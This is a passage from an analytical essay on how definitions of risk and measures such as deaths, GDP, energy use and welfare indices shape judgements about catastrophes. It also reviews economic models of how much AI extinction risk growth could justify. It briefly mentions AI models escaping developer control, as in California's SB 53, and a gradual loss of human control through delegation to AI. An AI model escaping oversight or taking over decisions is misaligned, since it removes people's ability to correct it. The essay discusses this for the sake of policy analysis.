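Even a plain count of deaths involves judgements. It gives a man of 85 the same weight as a girl of 5, whereas a measure of lost life expectancy gives the girl far more. The count also treats a motorcyclist who chose to ride the same as the pedestrian he hits, and it leaves out people who spend years afraid of an illness they never get. An analyst who declares all deaths equal is also making a judgement, as the National Academies point out.

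Illness is even harder to measure. One option is to use the value of lost working time, but this gives no weight to the health of people without paid jobs. In the replacement scenario, once machines did nearly all the work, the measured burden of illness would, absurdly, almost disappear, however many people were ill.

Some events kill few people but do great damage in other ways. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, so on a count of deaths it ranks below a single fatal car crash. Yet it devastated the company that ran the plant, raised the cost of nuclear power and led operators around the world to run their reactors less. In Brazil in 1987, two men looking for scrap metal forced open a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and about fifty needed treatment. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of farm products from across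 the state fell by half.

A register that used only deaths or only money would therefore misplace one of the two accidents. Fischhoff concludes more generally that definitions with a single dimension favour technologies that cause several kinds of harm. If only deaths count, a plant that kills two people a year looks worse than one that kills one person, makes a hundred ill and poisons a river.

The analyst also has to decide where a hazard begins and ends. Fischhoff reports that much of the bitterness in past comparisons of energy technologies was about back-up supplies. If a coal plant takes over whenever the sun goes down, the ranking may depend on whether the analyst counts coal miners' deaths against solar power or against coal. The way hazards are grouped matters too. Lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about, while the lead solder in tuna cans, which is part of it, may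 not. Harriss and Hohenemser concluded in 1978 that controls on mercury had not reduced the total released. Many small polluters had replaced a few big ones, so a register with one entry per factory could have shown an improvement.

### What official definitions leave out

Officials and lawmakers have to settle these questions in advance, and the definitions they write contain a measure even when they never mention one.

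The UK government's seven dimensions of impact cover much more than deaths and money, so Three Mile Island would score on its scale. But the highest of its five impact bands, "catastrophic", already includes a severe pandemic. Human extinction would fall in the same band, even though it is a hundred times worse on the survival measure in the table above. This does little harm in a register meant for emergency planners, who can do nothing after an extinction, but it would matter if somebody used the same grid to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

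The register's five-year horizon is also too short to capture thirty years of stagnation, which may not look like an emergency in any single year. The government's separate assessment of chronic risks includes AI, so the replacement scenario could at least be recorded there. Officials would still have to decide whether an economy that had grown tenfold without its people had eroded or flourished.

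The World Economic Forum's annual reports on global risks define a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Including conditions as well as events allows the definition to cover slow harms. Stagnation might count, depending on whether "harm" means a fall below today's GDP or below its expected path, which the definition doesn't specify. Replacement could be excluded, because GDP would rise, the population would hold steady, and natural resources might be no worse off.

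California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most capable AI models, is narrower. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Ten incidents that each killed 40 people would fall below the threshold, despite 400 deaths in total. If a company lawfully replaced a million workers, the job losses would not count toward the threshold, because they are neither injuries nor property damage.

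The definition is narrow for a good reason. A company needs to know what the law requires of it, and a slow loss of influence has no clear date for reporting. The definition would mislead only if people took it as a complete list of what AI could do to a society.

According to the National Academies, officials usually justify a short list of outcomes by assuming that protecting people against those outcomes will also protect them against the rest, because environmental and health hazards tend to go together. For example, controls on smoke that causes cancer will probably prevent some asthma as well. The National Academies warn that this assumption gets weaker as the outcomes of concern extend to psychological, social and economic effects. Replacement is an extreme case of this weakness, since output and human welfare move in opposite directions.

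*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could lose their influence without any acute disaster. Institutions would delegate more and more decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them, until people had no realistic way to take the decisions back. Everyone could survive and even prosper materially during this process, so an analyst who watched only deaths, damage and GDP could not tell whether it was happening. The paper does not estimate how likely such a loss is, and it adds that delegation alone doesn't establish one, because people may keep the power to reverse it.

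### Whether risk is a plain fact

An engineer might object that this gives too much weight to people's values, which have no effect on whether a bridge's steel is strong enough to hold. To be useful, she might say, risk management should establish the facts and leave values to politicians.

She is right that much can depend on the facts. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, radioactive caesium fell on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. As the National Academies recount, British scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium quickly, and officials told farmers that the problem would last a few weeks. The scientists' assumption apparently came from the clay soils of southern England. Cumbria's acidic soils, rich in organic matter, left the caesium available to the grass, which the sheep ate, and the contamination lasted much longer than predicted. Correcting the officials'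 advice would have required better knowledge of the soil rather than different values.

In the formula, facts like these determine which scenarios are possible and how probable they are, but they do not determine H. The caesium might have mattered because of illness among people who ate lamb, or because of the farmers' lost income. The farmers also lost control of their own work, because officials required them to apply for permission five days before a sale, and they were used to deciding quickly as the market and the health of their lambs changed. Soil chemistry can't be used to work out how many days of lost freedom are as bad as one case of cancer.

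The engineer could ask for a full, unweighted list of consequences. Such a list would be honest and often useful, but it would not rank the options unless one was better in every respect. If she recommended a costly repair to one bridge over a cheap repair to another, she would be weighing lives against money.

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. He writes that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution, because a different definition would probably rank the options differently. He calls defining risk "an exercise in power". The coal figures support his argument, since a mine owner and a union could each choose a true number that suited them.

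His claim is too strong when all the reasonable measures agree. If the islanders could build their sea wall offshore without losing any fields, the analyst who counted people and the one who counted grain would both want it, provided it was cheap enough. Controlling the definition gives someone power only when the options trade one kind of loss for another. Large decisions about a civilisation often involve such trades, but an analyst should check before assuming so.

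### Whether every measure agrees about extinction

The choice of measure might seem not to matter for human extinction. People who disagree about coal mines and sea walls can surely agree that nobody should be exterminated, so a risk manager who works on the worst dangers could perhaps leave the choice to others.

The table already contains a counterexample, because output stays at 1,000 when people die out and their machines carry on. One could reasonably reply that this disqualifies output as a sensible measure, but that is a judgement about what H ought to value, and it has to come before the agreement it is supposed to explain. The fault in the output measure is also easy to miss, because at present an event that killed everyone would end production too. A minister who watched only GDP would have good reason to prevent such an event until the economy could run without people.

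Two measures can both rank extinction as the worst outcome and still imply vastly different limits on how much risk of it to accept. The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) examined fears that collisions in a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical grounds for dismissing the idea. Two groups also calculated upper limits on its probability, using the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars. One group's main result was a chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

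Both groups at first presented their low limits on the probability as reassuring in themselves. Kent multiplied one group's limit by the number of people alive, about six billion, and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000. The true risk may have been far lower or zero, but few laboratories would call an experiment safe because it would kill at most 120 people on average. The second group later withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the limits, after Kent had criticised them.

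Kent then worked out what chance of catastrophe would be consistent with the way governments already limit radiation hazards. He concluded that it should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists had considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the bomb, was later quoted as saying that he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation lay behind the risk figure. Compton was also weighing a wartime weapon, and his limit was for a single occasion. Still, it is about three billion times higher than Kent's yearly limit, even though neither man thought extinction unimportant.

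Counting future people widens the gap further. Suppose 130 million babies would be born each year for the next 4,600 years, about 600 billion in all. If H counts them equally with the living, the collider limit rises from 120 expected deaths to about 12,000 lives lost or prevented. Economists often discount the future, giving later benefits and harms less weight. At 3% a year, those 600 billion lives count as only about 4.3 billion, and the limit is a little over 200. The National Academies note that discounting reduces risks more than a generation or two away almost to zero, and that many people find this unacceptable. An analyst who does not discount could justify spending nearly sixty times as much to prevent extinction as one who does, even though both would rank it as the worst outcome.

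## Growth-centred measures and the danger they accept

The analyst who judged the island by its harvest used a growth-centred measure, as does a minister who judges a year by how much the economy grew. An advantage of these measures is that people can calculate them. But they count different things, and not all of their inventors meant them to show how well a civilisation is doing.

### What GDP adds up

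Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. The word "final" prevents double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells a loaf for £3. GDP rises by £3 rather than £6, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour and the wheat. Statisticians can reach the same total by adding up what people spend:

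GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

To compare one year with another, they remove the effect of inflation, which gives real GDP. Dividing by the population gives GDP per head.

Prices give statisticians a common unit for adding up different goods and services, such as steel and haircuts, which the two Risk-First models lack. But prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. A £50 bottle of wine adds as much to the total as fifty £1 loaves, even if someone nearby is hungry.

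GDP leaves out leisure and most unpaid work. A father who looks after his own children adds nothing to it, but two fathers who paid each other to look after each other's children would raise it. GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not subtract the wear on machines and buildings. Similarly, when a country fells a forest, GDP includes the timber but does not subtract the loss of the trees. Simon Kuznets, the economist who drew up early American national accounts, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could scarcely be inferred from its income.

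Another problem for risk management is that GDP covers one period at a time, so it does not record danger. If an economy adopts a technology with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, its GDP will be the same as that of an equally productive but safer economy until the disaster happens.

### Energy, cities and weapons

In 1964 the astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the amount of energy they can use. He was thinking of hypothetical civilisations elsewhere in the universe. A Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous score:

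K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. On Sagan's version, Type I corresponds to 10^16 watts, and each further type needs ten billion times as much. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10^13. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. Reaching Type I would take 500 times as much power, or about 314 years of growth at 2% a year.

Because K is logarithmic, it is an odd measure to use for risk. If a catastrophe cut the world's energy use by 90%, K would fall by only 0.1, to 0.63, but if energy use fell to zero, K would fall without limit. An analyst who put K into the loss formula would treat a disaster that killed nine people in ten as a small loss and a complete shutdown as an infinite one, though the loss would be finite if even a few machines kept running.

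In *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization*, Dobruskin (2021) defends using energy to translate human activity into physics, because no activity is possible without it. He compares the loss of detail to physicists treating a car or a planet as a single moving point. This is a good reason to use energy to indicate how much people are doing, but a weaker reason to use it to measure health, because waste also raises energy use, as when a draughty house needs more heating than a well-built one.

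Dobruskin uses energy to measure damage. He counts all the fuel people burn because, he points out, fuel burned with zero efficiency would harm the planet as much as fuel burned usefully. He expects nature to counteract energy production until people produce less, and warns that civilisation could otherwise collapse. The forecast is weakly supported because it applies a principle about chemical systems in equilibrium to the whole planet, and only qualitatively. Still, his argument shows that one analyst can count burning coal as progress while another counts the same coal as harm.

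The historian Ian Morris built a broader index to compare the "social development" of Eastern and Western societies since the last ice age. By this he means, roughly, a society's ability to get things done in the world. The index has four parts: energy captured per person, the size of the largest city (a proxy for organisation), capacity for war, and information technology. The society that ranked highest on each part in the year 2000 gets 250 points for it, so the maximum is 1,000. The West scored about 906 that year, losing points only on cities because Tokyo was larger than New York.

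Morris does not present a high score on his index as moral praise. The index does require a human population, since an economy of machines alone would have no inhabited cities and nobody to divide the energy between. But weapons also raise the score, including weapons that could end the civilisation, as long as they are not used. The West's score for war-making rose from about 5 points in 1900 to 250 in 2000, partly because of nuclear arms.

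### Growth as a purpose

Kardashev and Morris were describing civilisations, whereas effective accelerationists think that civilisations ought to pursue energy and complexity. Their online movement, often called "e/acc", began in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and another pseudonymous author, starts from thermodynamics. Matter tends to form structures that are good at capturing and using free energy (energy available to do work). Living things are such structures, and on this view so are markets and intelligent machines. Verdon and his co-author conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping larger and cleverer civilisations to emerge. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life, which brings them close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines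 to replace humanity.

Even if the physics is right, it does not show that people should help the process along. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does, but that is no reason to start one. The principle also includes no formula for complexity, so an analyst could not use it to choose between a civilisation with more energy and one with a richer structure.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist sympathetic to the movement, makes a more familiar argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold. But he also argues that growth improves human lives, and that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He treats growth here as a means to better lives, so evidence about human lives could count against it.

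### Longer lives, compounding and money for protection

People in rich countries live longer than people in poor ones, and the whole world has become richer and longer-lived since the Industrial Revolution. Some of the new wealth paid for food, sewers and hospitals. But the demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to other changes, such as the spread of medical knowledge, which could help people who were still poor.

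A defender of growth could reply that much of this knowledge came from science, which rich societies pay for. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) counts the effects of research on both health and income. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

But science can also shorten lives, and Clancy's main worry is that advances in biology will let terrorists engineer deadly viruses. He calculates that, assuming no risk to civilisation as a whole, extra deaths of about 0.15% of the population a year would cancel the benefits of faster science. In a population of eight billion, that is about 12 million deaths a year, so by this calculation faster science could kill millions of people annually and still be beneficial overall.

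To judge whether the danger is that large, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast long-run risks. About half were experts, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 10.25% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 4%. Clancy finds that the forecasts imply a death toll well below his break-even level.

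The result changes once Clancy includes extinction. His estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times higher with the experts' forecasts than with the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a bad bet for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be a bad bet. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he accepts that there is little evidence on how much the future is worth. GDP growth could not settle the matter, because it measures neither the probability of extinction nor the value of what would be lost.

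Growth compounds, so a policy that slows it slightly can leave future people much poorer. An economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 2% is more than seven times as large. Risks also accumulate, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction would give humanity only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Compounding also brings any physical limit closer than it seems. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, notes that the world economy has been doubling roughly every 35 years, along with population and energy use. At that rate, energy use would grow a thousandfold in 350 years. Naudé compares this growth to cancer. In some models of cancer, a cell must pass through several unlikely stages before it multiplies out of control. He argues that the Industrial Revolution likewise needed at least six "hard steps", including a large enough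 population and enough knowledge, and that once humanity had cleared them, the economy entered a spiral of growth that will end when it reaches a lethal burden. He puts the thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence.

The comparison cannot support such precise dates. Cancer researchers can estimate the number of steps from how often the disease appears at different ages in thousands of patients, but Naudé has a single industrial revolution to study. He also assumes there were six steps when he dates its start to about 1700. And unlike a tumour, an economy can grow by using the same materials better, for instance when a doctor replaces a useless drug with an effective one. The arithmetic of doubling is sound for energy and materials, but it does not show that everything counted in GDP must reach the same limit.

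The last part of the case is that wealth pays for protection. A family short of food will buy bread before a smoke alarm, and economists expect whole societies to behave in the same way. Clancy cites several signs that they do. In rich countries, health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These are correlations, as he says, but they fit the theory.

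Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can make extinction less likely. Suppose the world faces a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% until it develops better defences, which will take a century at the present pace. The total risk is about 9.5%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last only 50 years and the total risk would fall to about 4.9%. If technology stopped where it is, the 0.1% risk would continue every year and extinction would eventually be almost certain.

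In their fuller model, a planner can also give up consumption to reduce the risk. Early on, people are poor and take risks to become richer. Later, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves economists have drawn for inequality and pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to be careful now.

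The argument works only if defences speed up along with dangers. Suppose an engineered virus would become possible in 2040 and a defence against it in 2050. If extra funding for biology brings the virus forward to 2035 but leaves the defence at 2050, the dangerous period grows from ten years to fifteen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration. The result also assumes that danger comes from living with a technology. If the danger comes from inventing it, going faster only brings the same risks sooner, while stopping would avoid the later ones.

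Governments also may not respond as the planner does. In a 2020 forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as if all of humanity chose it together, weighing consumption against danger. In practice, a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. A richer world might therefore still spend too little on safety. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Growth can conflict with survival only above that rate.

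### How much extinction risk growth can justify

If growth does bring a risk of extinction, someone has to decide how much risk is worth taking. The economist Charles Jones works this out in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that also appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g but carries a chance d of killing everyone. After T years, the probability of survival is e^(−dT), and each survivor's consumption has grown from c₀ to

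c = c₀ × e^(gT)

Jones treats all of the growth and all of the risk as happening at once. If humanity survives, people consume c every year from then on. A function u(c) gives the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year at that level, and being dead counts as zero. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−dT) × N × u(c) / ρ

Now consider using the AI for a little longer. The expected loss is d × u(c), since there is a further chance d of losing everything. The expected gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. N and ρ multiply both sides equally and so drop out. It is worth continuing as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which means as long as

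u(c) / (u′(c) × c) < g / d

The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which Jones converts into roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. With consumption of about $40,000 per person, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The right side compares the growth from AI with its danger, and equals 10 if g is 10% and d is 1%. Society should therefore use the AI until growing wealth has raised the value of a year of life from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

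How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If consumption starts at 1, the utility function that gives a starting value of 6 is u = 6 + ln c, and the left side of the rule is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has risen almost 55-fold. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, and a planner with logarithmic utility accepts that risk to make everyone almost 55 times richer if humanity survives.

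The curvature of the utility function measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2, the function is u = 7 − 1/c, and the left side of the rule becomes 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes about 4.5 years, with a 4.4% chance of extinction. A curvature of 3 reduces these figures to 2.4 years and about 2%.

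The answer falls so sharply because utility now has a ceiling. At today's consumption, u is 6, and it can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better than it is now, while extinction would eliminate all of life's value.

A planner who wanted only to maximise output would never stop, because with u = c the left side of the rule is always 1, which is below 10. After a century the chance of survival would be 37%, but output would have grown 22,000-fold if people survived, so expected output would be about 8,100 times today's. After five centuries the chance of survival would be below 1%, and expected output would still be rising. The planner would continue until extinction was practically certain, even though output falls to zero after extinction in the formula. If machines could keep producing without people, he would have even less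 reason to stop.

Jones describes his two yearly risks, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up" and uses them to show how much depends on them. On his figures, using AI is worthwhile only if growth, g, is at least six times the yearly risk, d. If d is 2%, g/d is 5, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

The rule's answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her own annual consumption, so she would gain from more than 11 years of AI despite an extinction risk of nearly 11%. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 times her own and would want to stop at once. Extinction would kill them both, so they can't each choose their own level of risk.

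### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI cures diseases. In this model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. In half of the cases, AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

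| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives doubled | Infinite consumption, lives doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, going from fast growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk, but doubling lifespans raises it about sixfold. Another holiday is worth little to someone who has already had ten this year, whereas in the model another year of life is worth as much as the one before. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". If the same number of people were born each year and everyone lived twice as long, the population would eventually double, and so would total welfare. A planner who cared only about that total and did not discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction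 to double lifespans.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the benefit reaches many more generations. But this calculation assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same gains a century later, AI would only bring them forward by a century, and a patient planner would have much less reason to accept the risk.

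Like the island's analyst, Jones's planner gives no extra weight to losing everyone at once. Jones notes that many people would give it extra weight, and that would lower every figure in the table.

### Later estimates and what to spend

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The term "p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% under AI, using a discount rate of 3%. With logarithmic utility, a planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit in their table is about 0.28% (their text has 0.0028%, apparently a slip). With a curvature of 2, it is about one in 87,000.

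Much of the gap between these limits and Jones's arises because the models set utility to zero at different levels of consumption. Jones chooses the zero point so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set it at minimum subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, which is hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety. Their strictest figures therefore deserve less weight than the result they share with Jones, that acceptable risk falls sharply once utility has a ceiling.

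Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but delayed. With logarithmic utility, their planner would be indifferent between ordinary growth for ever and 42 years of 30% growth followed by extinction. With a utility curvature of 1.5, the period of fast growth would have to last about 196 years. A planner who did not discount the future would choose ordinary growth in both cases.

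Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of curvature from individual behaviour are above 1, which favours the cautious results. But those estimates come from how people spread their spending over time or respond to ordinary risks, and nobody knows whether the same number should apply to a gamble with the whole species. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who could be far more willing to take risks than most people.

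Society can also wait. In a forum post titled *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden extends Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and the option to pause. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later corrected an error in his code, and a pause is now the best choice in some cases where it wasn't in the original version.

Recent work on growth also casts doubt on the assumed 10%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines can do nearly all of the "weak links" in production, the tasks that hold back all the others. A computer can do a calculation instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, draws the conclusion in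 its title from Jones's argument. The dangers may arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack a virology laboratory. In the stopping rule, slower growth with no less danger would lower g without lowering d. If AI raised growth by 3% a year, for instance, using it would be worthwhile only if the yearly extinction risk was below 0.5%.

If AI is coming anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

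Whether to spend that much depends on how far the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1%. Spending could cut that risk by at most half, and a whole year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations counted for nothing. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it.

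Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, justifies governments in spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A government that judged its success by GDP could not tell what such spending achieved, because a safety researcher's salary adds the same amount to GDP at once whether or not her work makes extinction less likely.

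## Human-centred measures and what they leave out

A government that wants to know whether its safety spending is worthwhile needs a measure that falls when people die or live badly. Human-centred measures are meant to do this, but they rely on different kinds of evidence. An official visiting the island could weigh the children, ask their parents how satisfied they are with their lives, or do both and combine the results into one score. These three approaches can lead to different conclusions about the island.

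### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen developed the best-known approach based on objective conditions. From 1979 onwards he argued that income was the wrong thing to compare, because people differ in what they can do with it. A bicycle gets most people to work, but someone who cannot move her legs may need an adapted car, and therefore a much higher income, to travel as easily as her neighbours.

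Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, reading a newspaper or taking part in village life. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat more. A measure of capabilities would capture this difference, which a measure of functionings would miss.

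Capabilities are hard to measure because an official can see what people do but not everything they could have done. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities because he thought each society should choose its own through public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did publish a list of ten, including bodily health, friendship and control over one's environment, which she took to cover political participation, property and work.

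A shorter list is easier to measure. According to *Years of good life is a well-being indicator designed to serve research* (Lutz, Striessnig and colleagues, 2021), Sen and two co-authors proposed three basic capabilities in 1992: basic health, basic material subsistence and the ability to think and learn. The United Nations' Human Development Index similarly measures health, income and education. On the island, the official could check whether a ten-year-old has enough to eat, can walk to the next village and can read a notice. But this short list omits political participation, so a well-fed, literate population with no vote would meet all three criteria despite falling short on Nussbaum's ten.

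Sen did not rely simply on asking people how they were, because he thought that people who have gone without for a long time may learn to expect little and stop complaining. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Sen cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows in that society were badly deprived, and it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier.

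### What people say about their lives

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and averaging the answers. This lets people decide for themselves what matters. A fisherman who cares about his boat and a grandmother who cares about her church can both answer without an expert deciding how much boats and churches are worth.

A single question gives little detail, so VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked many more in *The Global Flourishing Study*. They surveyed over 200,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of 21 countries and Hong Kong, and plan to question the same people every year for five years. Their flourishing index is the average of twelve answers, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Someone who answered 2 to both questions about money worries and 8 to the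 other ten would score 7.

In the first round, Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. The United States scored 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against ranking countries by these figures, since translations vary and people in different cultures may use the scale differently. They do not think Japan's result comes only from a habit of choosing middling numbers, because the pattern also appears when they reduce the answers to two categories.

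People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that declining religious practice may explain much of this, and they do not claim that wealth causes it. The finding still matters when choosing a measure, because a country can rise on GDP and financial security while falling on another part of the same index.

The results by age may be an early warning. Average flourishing was about 7.04 among adults under 50 and rose to 7.36 among those aged 80 or over. Earlier research on life satisfaction found more of a U-shape, with young adults doing better than the middle-aged. Today's young adults may become happier as they grow older, or their generation may stay worse off. The researchers cannot tell which from one round of the survey, so they plan to question the same people again.

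Their definition of flourishing includes "the contexts in which that person lives", such as the community and the environment, but they left these out of the index because cultures agree less about what makes a good community or government than about what makes a good life for one person. The survey does ask about trust, belonging and political voice, but the answers do not count towards the twelve-question score. Abolishing elections would change a country's score only if it made people unhappier, poorer or lonelier. The study also has no data from low-income countries, so it cannot show how well the index works where many people lack the basics on Sen's list.

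### A random life in France

Combined measures put objective conditions, and sometimes people's own reports, into one score. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) proposes one based on a thought experiment, in which somebody is about to live a whole life as a random person in France without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, or how long he will live. France's score is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States equally attractive to him.

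In their simplest version, the expected value of a life is

e × (ū + ln c + v − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and v is the value of leisure. The last term, σ²/2, is a deduction for inequality, since an extra euro benefits the rich less than the poor. The constant ū sets the value of being alive for a year, and Jones and Klenow choose it to match what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death.

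In 2005 French GDP per head was 67% of the American figure, and consumption was only 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, and their consumption was more equal. They also worked 535 hours a year per person, counting children and pensioners, while Americans worked 877. After including all this, Jones and Klenow put welfare in France at 92% of the American level.

Across the 13 countries with detailed data, GDP per head had a correlation of 0.98 with the welfare score. But the countries range from Malawi to the United States, so even a crude measure would put most of them in the right order. The typical gap between the two scores was still about 35%. An analyst could safely use GDP per head to tell a very poor country from a rich one, but not to decide whether France was doing better than Italy.

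Jones and Klenow's main method values each lost year of life at the country's own standard of living, so a year lost in a poorer country counts for less. Life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa in the years studied, yet short lives reduced South Africa's score by more. Jones and Klenow call the effect on very poor countries extreme, and they show that valuing the years at American living standards makes the losses much larger. If a risk manager used the main method to share out flood defences, saving a poor person's life would add less to the score than saving a rich person's.

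Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Their score uses the death rates of a single year and assumes they will stay fixed (*Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, 2016). Like GDP, the score would not register a dangerous new technology until people started dying.

### Counting only the good years

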